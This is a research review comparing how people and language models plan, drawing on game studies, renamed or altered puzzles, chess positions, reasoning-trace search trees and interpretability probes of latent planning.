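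People therefore improved at least as much by making fewer slips as by looking further ahead. Making fewer slips resembles a fall in a language model's step error rate.

The same trends appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app who played at least 100 games each. Both sets of results look gradual, but each point on the curves is an average over people.

Researchers have long disputed how much of expertise comes from looking ahead. The other main explanation is that experts recognise familiar patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the study as a contribution to this dispute. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from chess, which is mixed. In a 1946 study, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. Stronger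 players remembered positions better, and later work found that this advantage was specific to legal positions. But in some experiments, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely on search. One proposal is that better search turns novices into experts, while pattern recognition separates experts from grandmasters.

So a smooth improvement with practice doesn't reveal how people plan.

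### The first time someone plays a game

Beginners appear to look ahead very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to play a selection of 40 unfamiliar board games, plus noughts and crosses. Participants played each game once, against another newcomer. The researchers tested which of three computer models best predicted their moves. One model chose moves at random, one searched about five moves deep using a sophisticated method to score positions, and one looked a single move ahead.

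Collins and colleagues found that the single-move model predicted people's choices best in 37 of the 41 games. This model scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then usually picks one of the better moves. It accounted for more than half of the pattern of moves for 243 of the 302 players. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, models that searched deeper did about as well.

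Estimates of how far ahead people plan depend on the model used, so the two board-game studies together don't show that people start by looking one move ahead and work up to five or six. With van Opheusden and colleagues' model, the estimate is about four to six moves, but the researchers explain that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they let it stop earlier, the estimates were lower but still rose with experience, so the increase is better established than any particular depth.

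On a new game, most people seem to use a quick rule that works fairly well and doesn't require planning far ahead. These results also complicate the assumption that people search for plans while models only follow procedures.

### Learning Twenty Questions

A few studies have compared how people and models learn from the same task. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Twenty Questions with a fixed list of 157 possible words. The best strategy is to ask questions that split the remaining words roughly in half. Players scored higher the sooner they found the word.

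Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) played five rounds and then wrote themselves a strategy. Using it improved their scores by 4% to 6%. In a longer test, they kept updating their strategies over 50 rounds. Claude's early advantage from experience shrank, GPT-4o gained little, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after five rounds.

Eight students played 20 rounds each, and all of them finished with a higher cumulative score than Claude, the best of the models. Wang, Guo and colleagues conclude that people learn faster, but the students could also have scored higher because they were better from the start. The models are also old, and newer ones may learn better.

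The researchers also mention that people improved noticeably after a single game. That is closer to a sudden gain than to slow improvement with practice, but a chart of cumulative averages would hide it. Suppose someone scores 0.2 in the first round, works out a good strategy and scores 0.4 in every round after that. The average is 0.30 after two rounds, 0.36 after five and 0.39 after 20, so the chart shows a steady climb even though the person improved only once.

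### Learning new video games

A more recent paper, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), compared people and models on simple video games whose rules the players had to discover. It used data from 32 people who each played six games in a brain scanner. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games in text. Objects appeared only as colours, so neither people nor models could tell from an object's name that it was a key or a door.

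People and models needed a similar number of steps to win a level for the first time, but people needed fewer for later wins on the same level. Their median for those wins was 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. People solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the best model and 11% for the worst.

Some models wasted steps by replaying their first winning route exactly, detours included, even when they had described a shorter route in their reasoning. A model might go to a locked door, fetch the key and return to the door, then repeat the useless first trip on its next attempt. Smaller models also repeated a route when other characters had moved. This repetition decreased in larger Qwen models and was almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it is not a general feature of language models.

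People's improvement looks more sudden than gradual. Once they had worked out the rules and won, they could usually win again quickly. Several models improved less because they copied a successful attempt instead of using what they had learned from it.

The conditions differed in ways that could help either side. People had 60 seconds per level, while models had a step limit but no time limit. The models' instructions included general hints about games of this kind, and their conversation history kept every earlier position, move and piece of reasoning. People had to rely on memory but could see the whole screen, and most had probably played video games before. To make the results comparable, the researchers counted human attempts on each level only up to two wins in a row, the point at which models moved on.

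### Sudden solutions and misleading averages

Human problem solving can be abrupt. In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. On algebra problems, the ratings rose as people worked. On insight problems, which usually require seeing the problem in a new way, the ratings stayed low until shortly before people found the answer. In a typical insight problem, people are told that the lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover it completely on day 60, and are asked when the lake was half covered. Someone who has been stuck may suddenly see that the answer is day 59.

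The ratings measured how close people felt to a solution, and people may make progress without noticing it. They also tracked progress within one attempt, not how success changes with difficulty. Still, the result makes it hard to treat gradual progress as typical of people in general. Moving blocks one by one is more like the algebra problems, since each step visibly brings the goal closer. A river crossing may be more like an insight problem if the solution depends on noticing that someone has to go back.

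Averages can also make abrupt changes look gradual. William Estes (1956) explained in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* that a smooth learning curve for a group doesn't show that anyone in it learned smoothly. If each person goes from failing to succeeding in one step, but at different times, the group's success rate rises gradually.

The same thing happens with difficulty. Suppose five people can solve every problem up to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 blocks respectively, and no larger ones. At those five sizes, the group's success rates are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The group's rate declines gradually even though each person's drops straight from 100% to 0%.

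Averaging also smooths models' results. Together, the three models that attempted all the escape puzzles solved 93%, 83%, 78%, 61% and 39% of them across the five tiers. Their combined score falls by 22 points between the last two tiers, while Gemini's own falls by 47. Comparing a group of people with a single model therefore exaggerates any difference in smoothness. Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap here, though, because the models' average still falls faster than the people's.

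The direct comparisons differ in whether they average over people and in what help they gave each side.

| Study | Human results | Advantages for people | Advantages for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Li and colleagues | Pooled | Anyone who did several puzzles could learn from earlier ones | None obvious, since the interface was the same |
| Zeller and colleagues | Shown for each person | Seven practice puzzles, feedback, and two participants who knew the task | No 30-second limit |
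| Valmeekam and colleagues | Pooled, one problem each | Practice, a list of actions and a bonus | None obvious |
| Wang, Insulla and Montanari | Pooled | Experience from the many puzzles each person solved | None obvious |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues | Shown for each person, as cumulative scores | Memory of all earlier rounds | A written strategy to consult |
| Botos and colleagues | Mostly pooled | A view of the whole screen and likely experience of video games | Hints, a full written record and no clock |

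Only the Rush Hour study shows individual people's performance declining as problems get harder. It had five participants and used puzzles of at most five moves, so it is weak evidence that individuals decline gradually on long planning problems. There is stronger evidence that people improve with experience, but several of the gains came quickly, after a single game or a first win.

A better comparison would give each person many problems of every size, under the same conditions as the models. It would also separate the length of a plan from the amount of looking ahead it requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a suitable task, in which players collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Players can solve some problems by always going to the nearest gem, while others require planning up to eight gems ahead.

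Researchers still couldn't test people and models in the same way. They can give a model the same problem repeatedly to separate its slips from its systematic failures, but people remember their earlier attempts. With people, researchers would have to use different, equally hard problems, and they could never be certain that a failure came from a slip and not from the problem itself.

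## Does changing a familiar problem expose recalled solutions?

Researchers can test whether a model recalls solutions by changing a familiar problem. One method, obfuscation, changes the names but keeps the structure. Another keeps most of the wording but changes the answer, so a model that relies on recall should give the old one. Models have often done worse on the changed versions, but some recent models do only slightly worse, and a drop in performance may have causes other than recall.

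### How the two changes work

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives an example of obfuscation in which the Blocksworld action "stack" becomes "act3" and the fact "on" becomes "pred7". Every plan for the original problem has a counterpart in the renamed one, so a conventional planner does just as well as before. Renaming removes the words that would prompt a model to recall a plan it remembers as a series of phrases such as "unstack C from A", but a model with a general procedure can still use it if it works out what each action does.

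The test works only if the model does not recognize the original puzzle. The prompt in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* reveals which puzzle it is, because it still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain" and the name "mystery-blocks" for the renamed version.

Another kind of test alters a familiar problem so that its answer changes. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of a puzzle about 100 closed lockers. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one, and so on. After 100 people, 10 lockers are open. The altered version stops after the second person, when 50 are open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

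That wrong answer suggests the model recalled a solution, because a model that tried to solve the short version and made a mistake would be unlikely to get exactly 10. Mistakes on a renamed problem are harder to interpret, since they can have many causes.

### Blocksworld under other names

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under other names. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report how models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, did on both versions. They also made a version with random strings as names, in case the Mystery names had appeared in training data.

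| Version | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

The earlier models solved almost none of the problems without the familiar names, as one would expect if they relied on recall. o1-preview also did much worse, but still solved more than a third of the problems when the names were random strings. The researchers also changed the prompt format for the random-string version, so the names may not explain all of the difference from Mystery Blocksworld.

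Another experiment suggests that recall doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4 received a translation of the Mystery names back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. If the new names had only hidden a solution that GPT-4 could otherwise recall, the translation should have restored most of its performance. But GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 34% in the ordinary version. It apparently had trouble translating and planning at the same time, so changing the names adds work as well as removing cues for recall.

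### Competition problems with and without names

Corrêa and colleagues made the same comparison with newer models and much harder problems. They took eight sets of rules, called domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, these included Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes onto marked squares, and Miconic, in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. The researchers generated 45 new problems per domain, 360 in all. Each model had one attempt at each problem and had to write a complete plan without tools. Any valid plan counted, however long. For the renamed version, they replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string.

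They also ran conventional planners for comparison, including LAMA and Scorpion Maidu. Scorpion Maidu had won the part of the 2023 competition that did not require the shortest plan.

| System | Solved with names | Solved without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
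| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, though the versions tested date from only four months apart (April and August 2025). Corrêa and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5's training in reasoning. Removing names also affects the strongest models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems without them, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro solved slightly more problems without names (39) than with them (35), which fits its similar results on the graph version. With one attempt per problem, small differences like these could be due to chance.

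Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 actions for an elevator problem. The problems were new, so the models could not have recalled these plans from their training data. But a model may have learned a routine that works for any number of passengers, such as fetching and delivering them one at a time.

The results for individual domains also suggest that models rely on routines. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than LAMA in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches (44 against 18), and in Spanner, which involves collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 against 15). Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well in domains like these, where the same actions repeat. LAMA did better at Sokoban, where a badly placed box can be impossible to retrieve, and at directing a team of planetary rovers.

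### Did the model see through the disguise?

In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the renamed domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages) and Floortile (painting floor tiles). It never identified the other four. If its good results without the original names depended on recognising the domain, its performance should have fallen more in the domains it did not recognise.

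| Domains | Solved with names | Solved without names |
|---|---|---|
| Four it recognised | 104 | 97 |
| Four it did not | 141 | 134 |

The model solved seven fewer problems in each group. Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that recalling the domain cannot explain the model's ability. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty and in how much helpful information their names contain. The model could also have used a familiar routine without naming the domain. For example, taking passengers between floors resembles many other delivery problems.

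### Names can help without prompting recall

A drop in performance after obfuscation may show that a model relies on helpful names rather than recalled plans. In the competition problems, there were no plans to recall, so the drop must have had another cause. The names may have reminded the models of a suitable procedure or made the rules easier to follow. An action called "drive" suggests that a truck will move to another place. If the action's name is a random string, the model has to look up its effects or keep track of them some other way. Each lookup is another chance to make a mistake, and people would probably make more mistakes with random names too.

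Malek and colleagues found a similar effect in a task with nothing to recall. They generated random logical formulas and asked models to pick the correct negation of each from four options. On the largest formulas, the reasoning model o3 was right 88% of the time when the names in the formulas were single letters, but only 62% when they were random strings of 20 characters. The researchers suggest that long random strings are harder to copy correctly because a model has to reproduce several tokens for each name. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% on the largest formulas with either kind of name.

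Renamed problems also require more reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on them and sometimes reached its limit, which may have caused some of its failures.

Misleading names could hurt a model's planning more than meaningless ones. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes training one language model to invent deceptive names that make planning harder for another. If "pick up" meant "put down", a model that followed the written rules would in principle have no trouble, while one that relied on the usual meanings would plan the wrong action. But a failure would show only that the names had influenced the model, not that it was trying to recall a plan.

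### Hard puzzles made easy

The locker puzzle is one of 97 well-known puzzles that Malek and colleagues made trivial with small edits. They call the results "unpuzzles". All ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions than on the originals, including these five:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
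| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Difficulty cannot explain this, because the models did worse on the easier problems. The written solutions also suggest recall. Human readers found that 22 of o1's 97 solutions and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reached a wrong answer by nearly repeating the solution to the original puzzle.

However, the scores exaggerate how often a small edit misleads a model, because people writing the easy versions were instructed to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models got them right.

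The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic. For example, a puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet became one about football fans who change teams. Every model they tested on these scored higher than it did on the easy versions with familiar wording. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. Unfamiliar wording helped here but hurt in Blocksworld. This would make sense if familiar wording prompts a model to reuse what it knows, which helps when the old solution still works and misleads the model when it doesn't.

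But this comparison is also biased, towards versions that models find easy. The researchers had models write the new settings, and rejected a rewritten puzzle if the model that wrote it could not solve it. For o3, which did not write any of them, the improvement amounts to only about three puzzles.

### More altered puzzles, and an impossible plan

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness using 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 solved 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and GPT-4o 30%. In the characteristic error, which the paper calls phantom recall, a model confidently gives a memorised solution that no longer fits.

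o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 failed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credit o3's written reasoning, although the two models also differ in other ways. Instructions helped as well. When the researchers told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions, their scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The models could evidently solve some of the puzzles they had failed.

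A model can give a wrong answer in a test like this without having recalled it. In one altered riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen, which the heat rules out. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. Because the altered version is still a trick question, a model could easily miss that answer without recalling the frozen river.

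Most of these puzzles ask for a single answer rather than a plan. In the closest planning equivalent, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 PlanBench problems impossible by adding one requirement to the goal. o1-preview recognised that 27 had no solution, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. If one of those full plans would have solved the original problem, it is like answering a changed puzzle with the answer to the original. But the model could also have produced it by following its usual procedure without noticing the contradiction in the goal.

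### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is just that a day has passed.

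The researchers also tested how well each model had memorised the real riddles. They gave the model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The last column shows how many riddles each model completed almost word for word.

| | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Riddles memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
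| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |

People did better on the riddles when the trick was removed, but models did worse. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a riddle as if it still had a trick.

The more closely a model reproduced a riddle's text, the more likely it was to solve the riddle and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. For each increase of one standard deviation in this measure, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. This is among the best evidence that models recall answers, because the models that reproduced the text more closely should have done better on both versions if they were simply more capable.

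But a model can recall a riddle without repeating its answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones.

Fascendini and colleagues tested the models without their reasoning modes, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The human participants had no time limit. Models that reason before answering might notice the change more often, as o3's results on the altered puzzles suggest, although o3 still failed 40% of those.

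The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, but the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. That helps explain why people did so much worse on the original riddles. Testing whether people are less easily misled by memory would require giving the altered versions to people who know the originals, some of whom might also answer that the horse is called Sunday.

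### Chess positions from familiar to strange

Instead of editing familiar problems, researchers can compare problems that a model is more or less likely to have seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three sets of 500 chess positions:

- The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
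- The less familiar positions came from starting a normal game and having each side make ten random legal moves. None of them appeared in the database.
- The strange positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

They asked several GPT models, as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, for the best move in each position. A chess program then calculated how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. This gives a graded measure of quality, unlike the pass-or-fail scores in the other tests.

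All the models played worse as the positions became less familiar. In the strange positions, models with little or no written reasoning did no better than a player that picks legal moves at random. Newer models played better, but improved less in the strange positions than in the familiar ones. Extra reasoning helped in all positions, but each additional token brought a smaller relative gain in the strange ones.

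Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their most robust evidence. The models made illegal moves at a sharply higher rate in strange positions. Because the rules of chess are the same in every position, a model that applied them reliably should not show this increase. The result suggests that the models' legal moves in ordinary positions depended partly on familiar patterns.

But the strange positions may also be inherently harder. Randomly placed pieces are likely to put the player to move in check more often than an ordinary opening does, and check makes most moves illegal. The comparison with random play is also harsh, because the scoring treats an illegal move as the worst possible mistake and the random player never makes one. A model could therefore score no better than random even if its legal moves were quite good.

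The study tested single moves, mostly with little reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about a reasoning model that writes a long plan. But it shows that recall need not be all or nothing, because a model can rely on a problem's resemblance to what it has seen and do gradually worse as that resemblance weakens.

### When new numbers make no difference

Changing a problem does not always make models do worse. In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed only the numbers in 159 geometry problems from Chinese school exams. In one problem, they changed the diameter of a circle from 6 to 12, which doubled the answer.

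Changing the problems made no significant difference to the performance of the five models tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the shortest problems, Gemini answered 97.6% correctly both before and after the change. On slightly longer ones, its score fell from 95.4% to 94.4%. No model gave the original answer to more than 2.5% of the changed problems, or about four of them.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models were reasoning rather than repeating memorised data. The results are good evidence that the models did not recall the final answers. But changing the numbers did not change the method, so a model that remembered the worked solution to the same problem, or a similar one, could have repeated the steps with the new numbers.

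This also explains why editing the puzzles hurt performance so much more. Reducing the locker puzzle to two people makes the original method unnecessary and its answer wrong, but the original method still works when a circle's diameter is doubled.

### Recalled answers and recalled procedures

These tests are therefore better at detecting recalled answers than recalled procedures. A recalled procedure can even go unnoticed when it no longer suits the problem. The chameleon puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, and the standard proof relies on a quantity that no meeting can change.

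The easy version starts with 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all end up the same colour. But it reached that answer by going through the old proof, finding that the obstacle had disappeared, and concluding that the change must be possible, without ever mentioning pairing them off. A test that scores only the answer would count this as a success.

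The same difficulty arises in planning. A model that has learned the table-first procedure can use it on a new Blocksworld problem, even when the names are random, once it works out which action lifts a block and which puts it down. Success would show that the model did not recall the plan, but it could have succeeded without comparing alternatives.

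## What do reasoning traces and internal activity show about how models plan?

To find out whether models compare alternatives, some researchers have analysed reasoning traces, and others have examined internal activity, the numbers a model computes to produce each token. They have found some looking ahead but little evidence of extensive search. Most of the models they could study in these ways are older or smaller than the ones that do best on planning problems.

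### Search trees from reasoning traces

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. The game is probably less common online than chess, so models should have fewer positions to recall.

The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models. They could analyse the reasoning of only 14, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, because models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 return only summaries of their reasoning. This left 9,696 traces, one for each turn. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, which starts from the current board and branches to every move the model considered, then to the replies it considered, and so on. As a check, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's trees reached the same depth in 98.6%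 of cases and were identical in 75%. Most of the others differed by a single move.

The models did not look very far ahead. The longest line of play in a trace averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, with each player's moves counted separately. People are estimated to look four to six moves ahead in the same game.

Models that considered more moves won more often. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. But with only 14 models to compare, the analysis could have missed a modest benefit.

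One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, it produced larger search trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that more search causes better play. However, the extra reasoning may also have helped the model read the board correctly, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Two ways to use a search tree

A model could write out a long line of play and then choose a move without using it. To test whether this happens, Chen and colleagues compared two rules for choosing a move from a tree. Both rules score a board by its patterns, such as how many open rows of three each player has.

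The shallow rule values a move by the score of the board immediately after it. The full-tree rule starts from the ends of the lines the model considered and works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the player. Here is an invented tree with two moves and two replies to each.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Value under the shallow rule | Value under the full-tree rule |
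|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 or 2 | 3 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0 |

The shallow rule favours A, which looks better at first. The full-tree rule favours B, because A gives the opponent a very strong reply.

Chen and colleagues fitted both rules to the moves of the 13 models with enough data, and the shallow rule predicted the moves better for all 13. On turns where only one of the rules predicted the actual move, the shallow rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a rule that searched the tree predicted people's moves better than a shallow one.

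The researchers also tried a blend of the two rules:

value = (1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × value from the replies

In the example, the choice switches from A to B once γ exceeds one third. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model, so deeper moves carried almost no weight. But when the researchers scored boards with a more general set of patterns, the best-fitting γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of the models. A γ of 0.44 would change the choice in the example, so we can't conclude that every model ignored deeper moves entirely.

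The comparison may also favour the shallow rule, because the score right after a move already reflects the opponent's threats, such as a row of three that needs one more piece. A player can therefore block an immediate win without examining any replies.

The full-tree rule can also mispredict moves when the tree is uneven. Suppose a model had considered replies to A but none to B. The rule would compare A's score after the opponent's best reply with B's score before any reply, which makes A look worse. If models search most deeply into the moves they already favour, the rule will tend to predict the wrong move even for a model that bases its choice on its search. The scores include an adjustment for whose turn it is, which may correct part of this bias.

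### Deleting parts of a trace

An experiment with three of the models avoids these problems. Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from a trace, gave the edited trace back to the model and had it choose a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final choice, and deleting only those changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted other paragraphs.

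| Further deletions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most analysis | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

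What a model writes about a move affects whether it chooses that move. Restoring the shallow paragraphs undid nearly all of the effect, and restoring the replies added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that models "generate deep lookahead but fail to act on it".

This conclusion may go too far, because the models did not rewrite the rest of the trace after the deletions. Suppose a model works through four moves and then writes that its candidate move looks strong. That sentence counts as shallow because it mentions only the next move, but restoring it would also bring back the result of the deeper search. The experiment shows that a model can answer without the deeper paragraphs in its trace, but those paragraphs may still have influenced what it wrote after them.

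The models also chose the same move 40% to 68% of the time when no analysis of it remained. The opening paragraphs, in which a model describes the board and looks for threats, may have been enough to suggest the move, or the model may have been likely to choose it from the start.

Chen and colleagues point out that they studied only one game and that the comparison with people mixes two methods. The depth of a model's tree comes from what the model wrote, and it might weigh a reply without mentioning it. Van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer people's depth from the moves those people played.

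A game also differs from a planning problem because a player can think again after every move, so looking one move ahead may be enough. A model that writes a 500-action plan has to get the whole sequence right. Still, Gemini 3 Pro used a steady number of reasoning tokens per action on Blocksworld, which doesn't suggest extensive search either.

### When the answer becomes readable inside the model

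If a model settled on its answer first and wrote the reasoning afterwards, its internal activity should contain the answer early in the trace. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers with probes, small networks trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they trained on the tasks.

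When the smaller model had to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, the probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit. The probe's accuracy then rose above 90%. When the task was to determine whether two points in a network are connected, the probe detected the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. On easier tasks, the probes detected a rough indication of the answer near the start.

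These results suggest that the models worked out their answers to multi-step tasks as they wrote. The results also fit a learned procedure better than recall of a finished answer. But the counting result is almost inevitable, since each additional digit can turn an even count into an odd one. A probe can also miss information that the model holds in a form the probe can't decode.

### Choosing a later word in advance

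Models can also plan without writing anything down. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it add a rhyming line. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a particular word or idea. Before the model began the new line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it ended the line with "habit".

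Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a general test. A model is planning for a later word if it has a feature that meets two conditions:

- The feature promotes the later word.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word no longer appears.

If the feature matters only just before the later word, the model is improvising.

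Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, showed no planning on the test. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. A model can therefore produce a good rhyme without choosing it in advance.

The researchers also tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They did not classify the other 36 as either. The test can be inconclusive if, for example, the later word already appears in the prompt or suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

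In one of the planning cases, the program had to compute n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" was already active when the model opened the first bracket of this formula. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model switched to a different method, which gave wrong answers.

They then tested the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. On the formula task, it had features for both the "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign feature, it wrote the right one. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction training improves a model's choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan. The planned tasks may also just have been harder.

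### How this kind of planning grows with size

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to it.

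The simplest test was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an accountant", so it has to anticipate the noun before it writes the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Among the middle-sized models, larger ones did better, and the largest model of all wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fixed many of the failures.

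The smaller models could work out the later word, but they failed because they did not use it to choose the verb. In problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", they often found the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In poems, the models planned much less. The 14-billion-parameter model found a strict rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time. To test whether the models had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the rhyming word and kept the words before it. With the same features amplified, the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after these words than after their original words. So the models planned forward to the rhyme but did not plan backward from it to choose the words before it. In a few cases, though, the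 largest model seemed to choose a word such as "night" shortly before writing "in the night".

For these simple grammatical choices, internal planning improved gradually with model size. But all five models are small by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had already shown longer-range planning in its rhymes.

Both studies also use "planning" to mean something weaker than what this report calls search. A model that settles on "accountant" and writes "an" has chosen a target word and adjusted the word before it to fit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" can be active together, but that does not show that the model worked out what would follow from each word and picked the better one.

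### Learning to look several steps ahead

The star-shaped graphs that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave to models are a better test of looking several steps ahead without writing a reasoning trace. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps. The researchers could not train that model, but they trained others on graphs of one depth at a time to see how many steps ahead each could learn to look.

A model with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are vastly larger, learned to look five steps ahead but did no better than chance at six.

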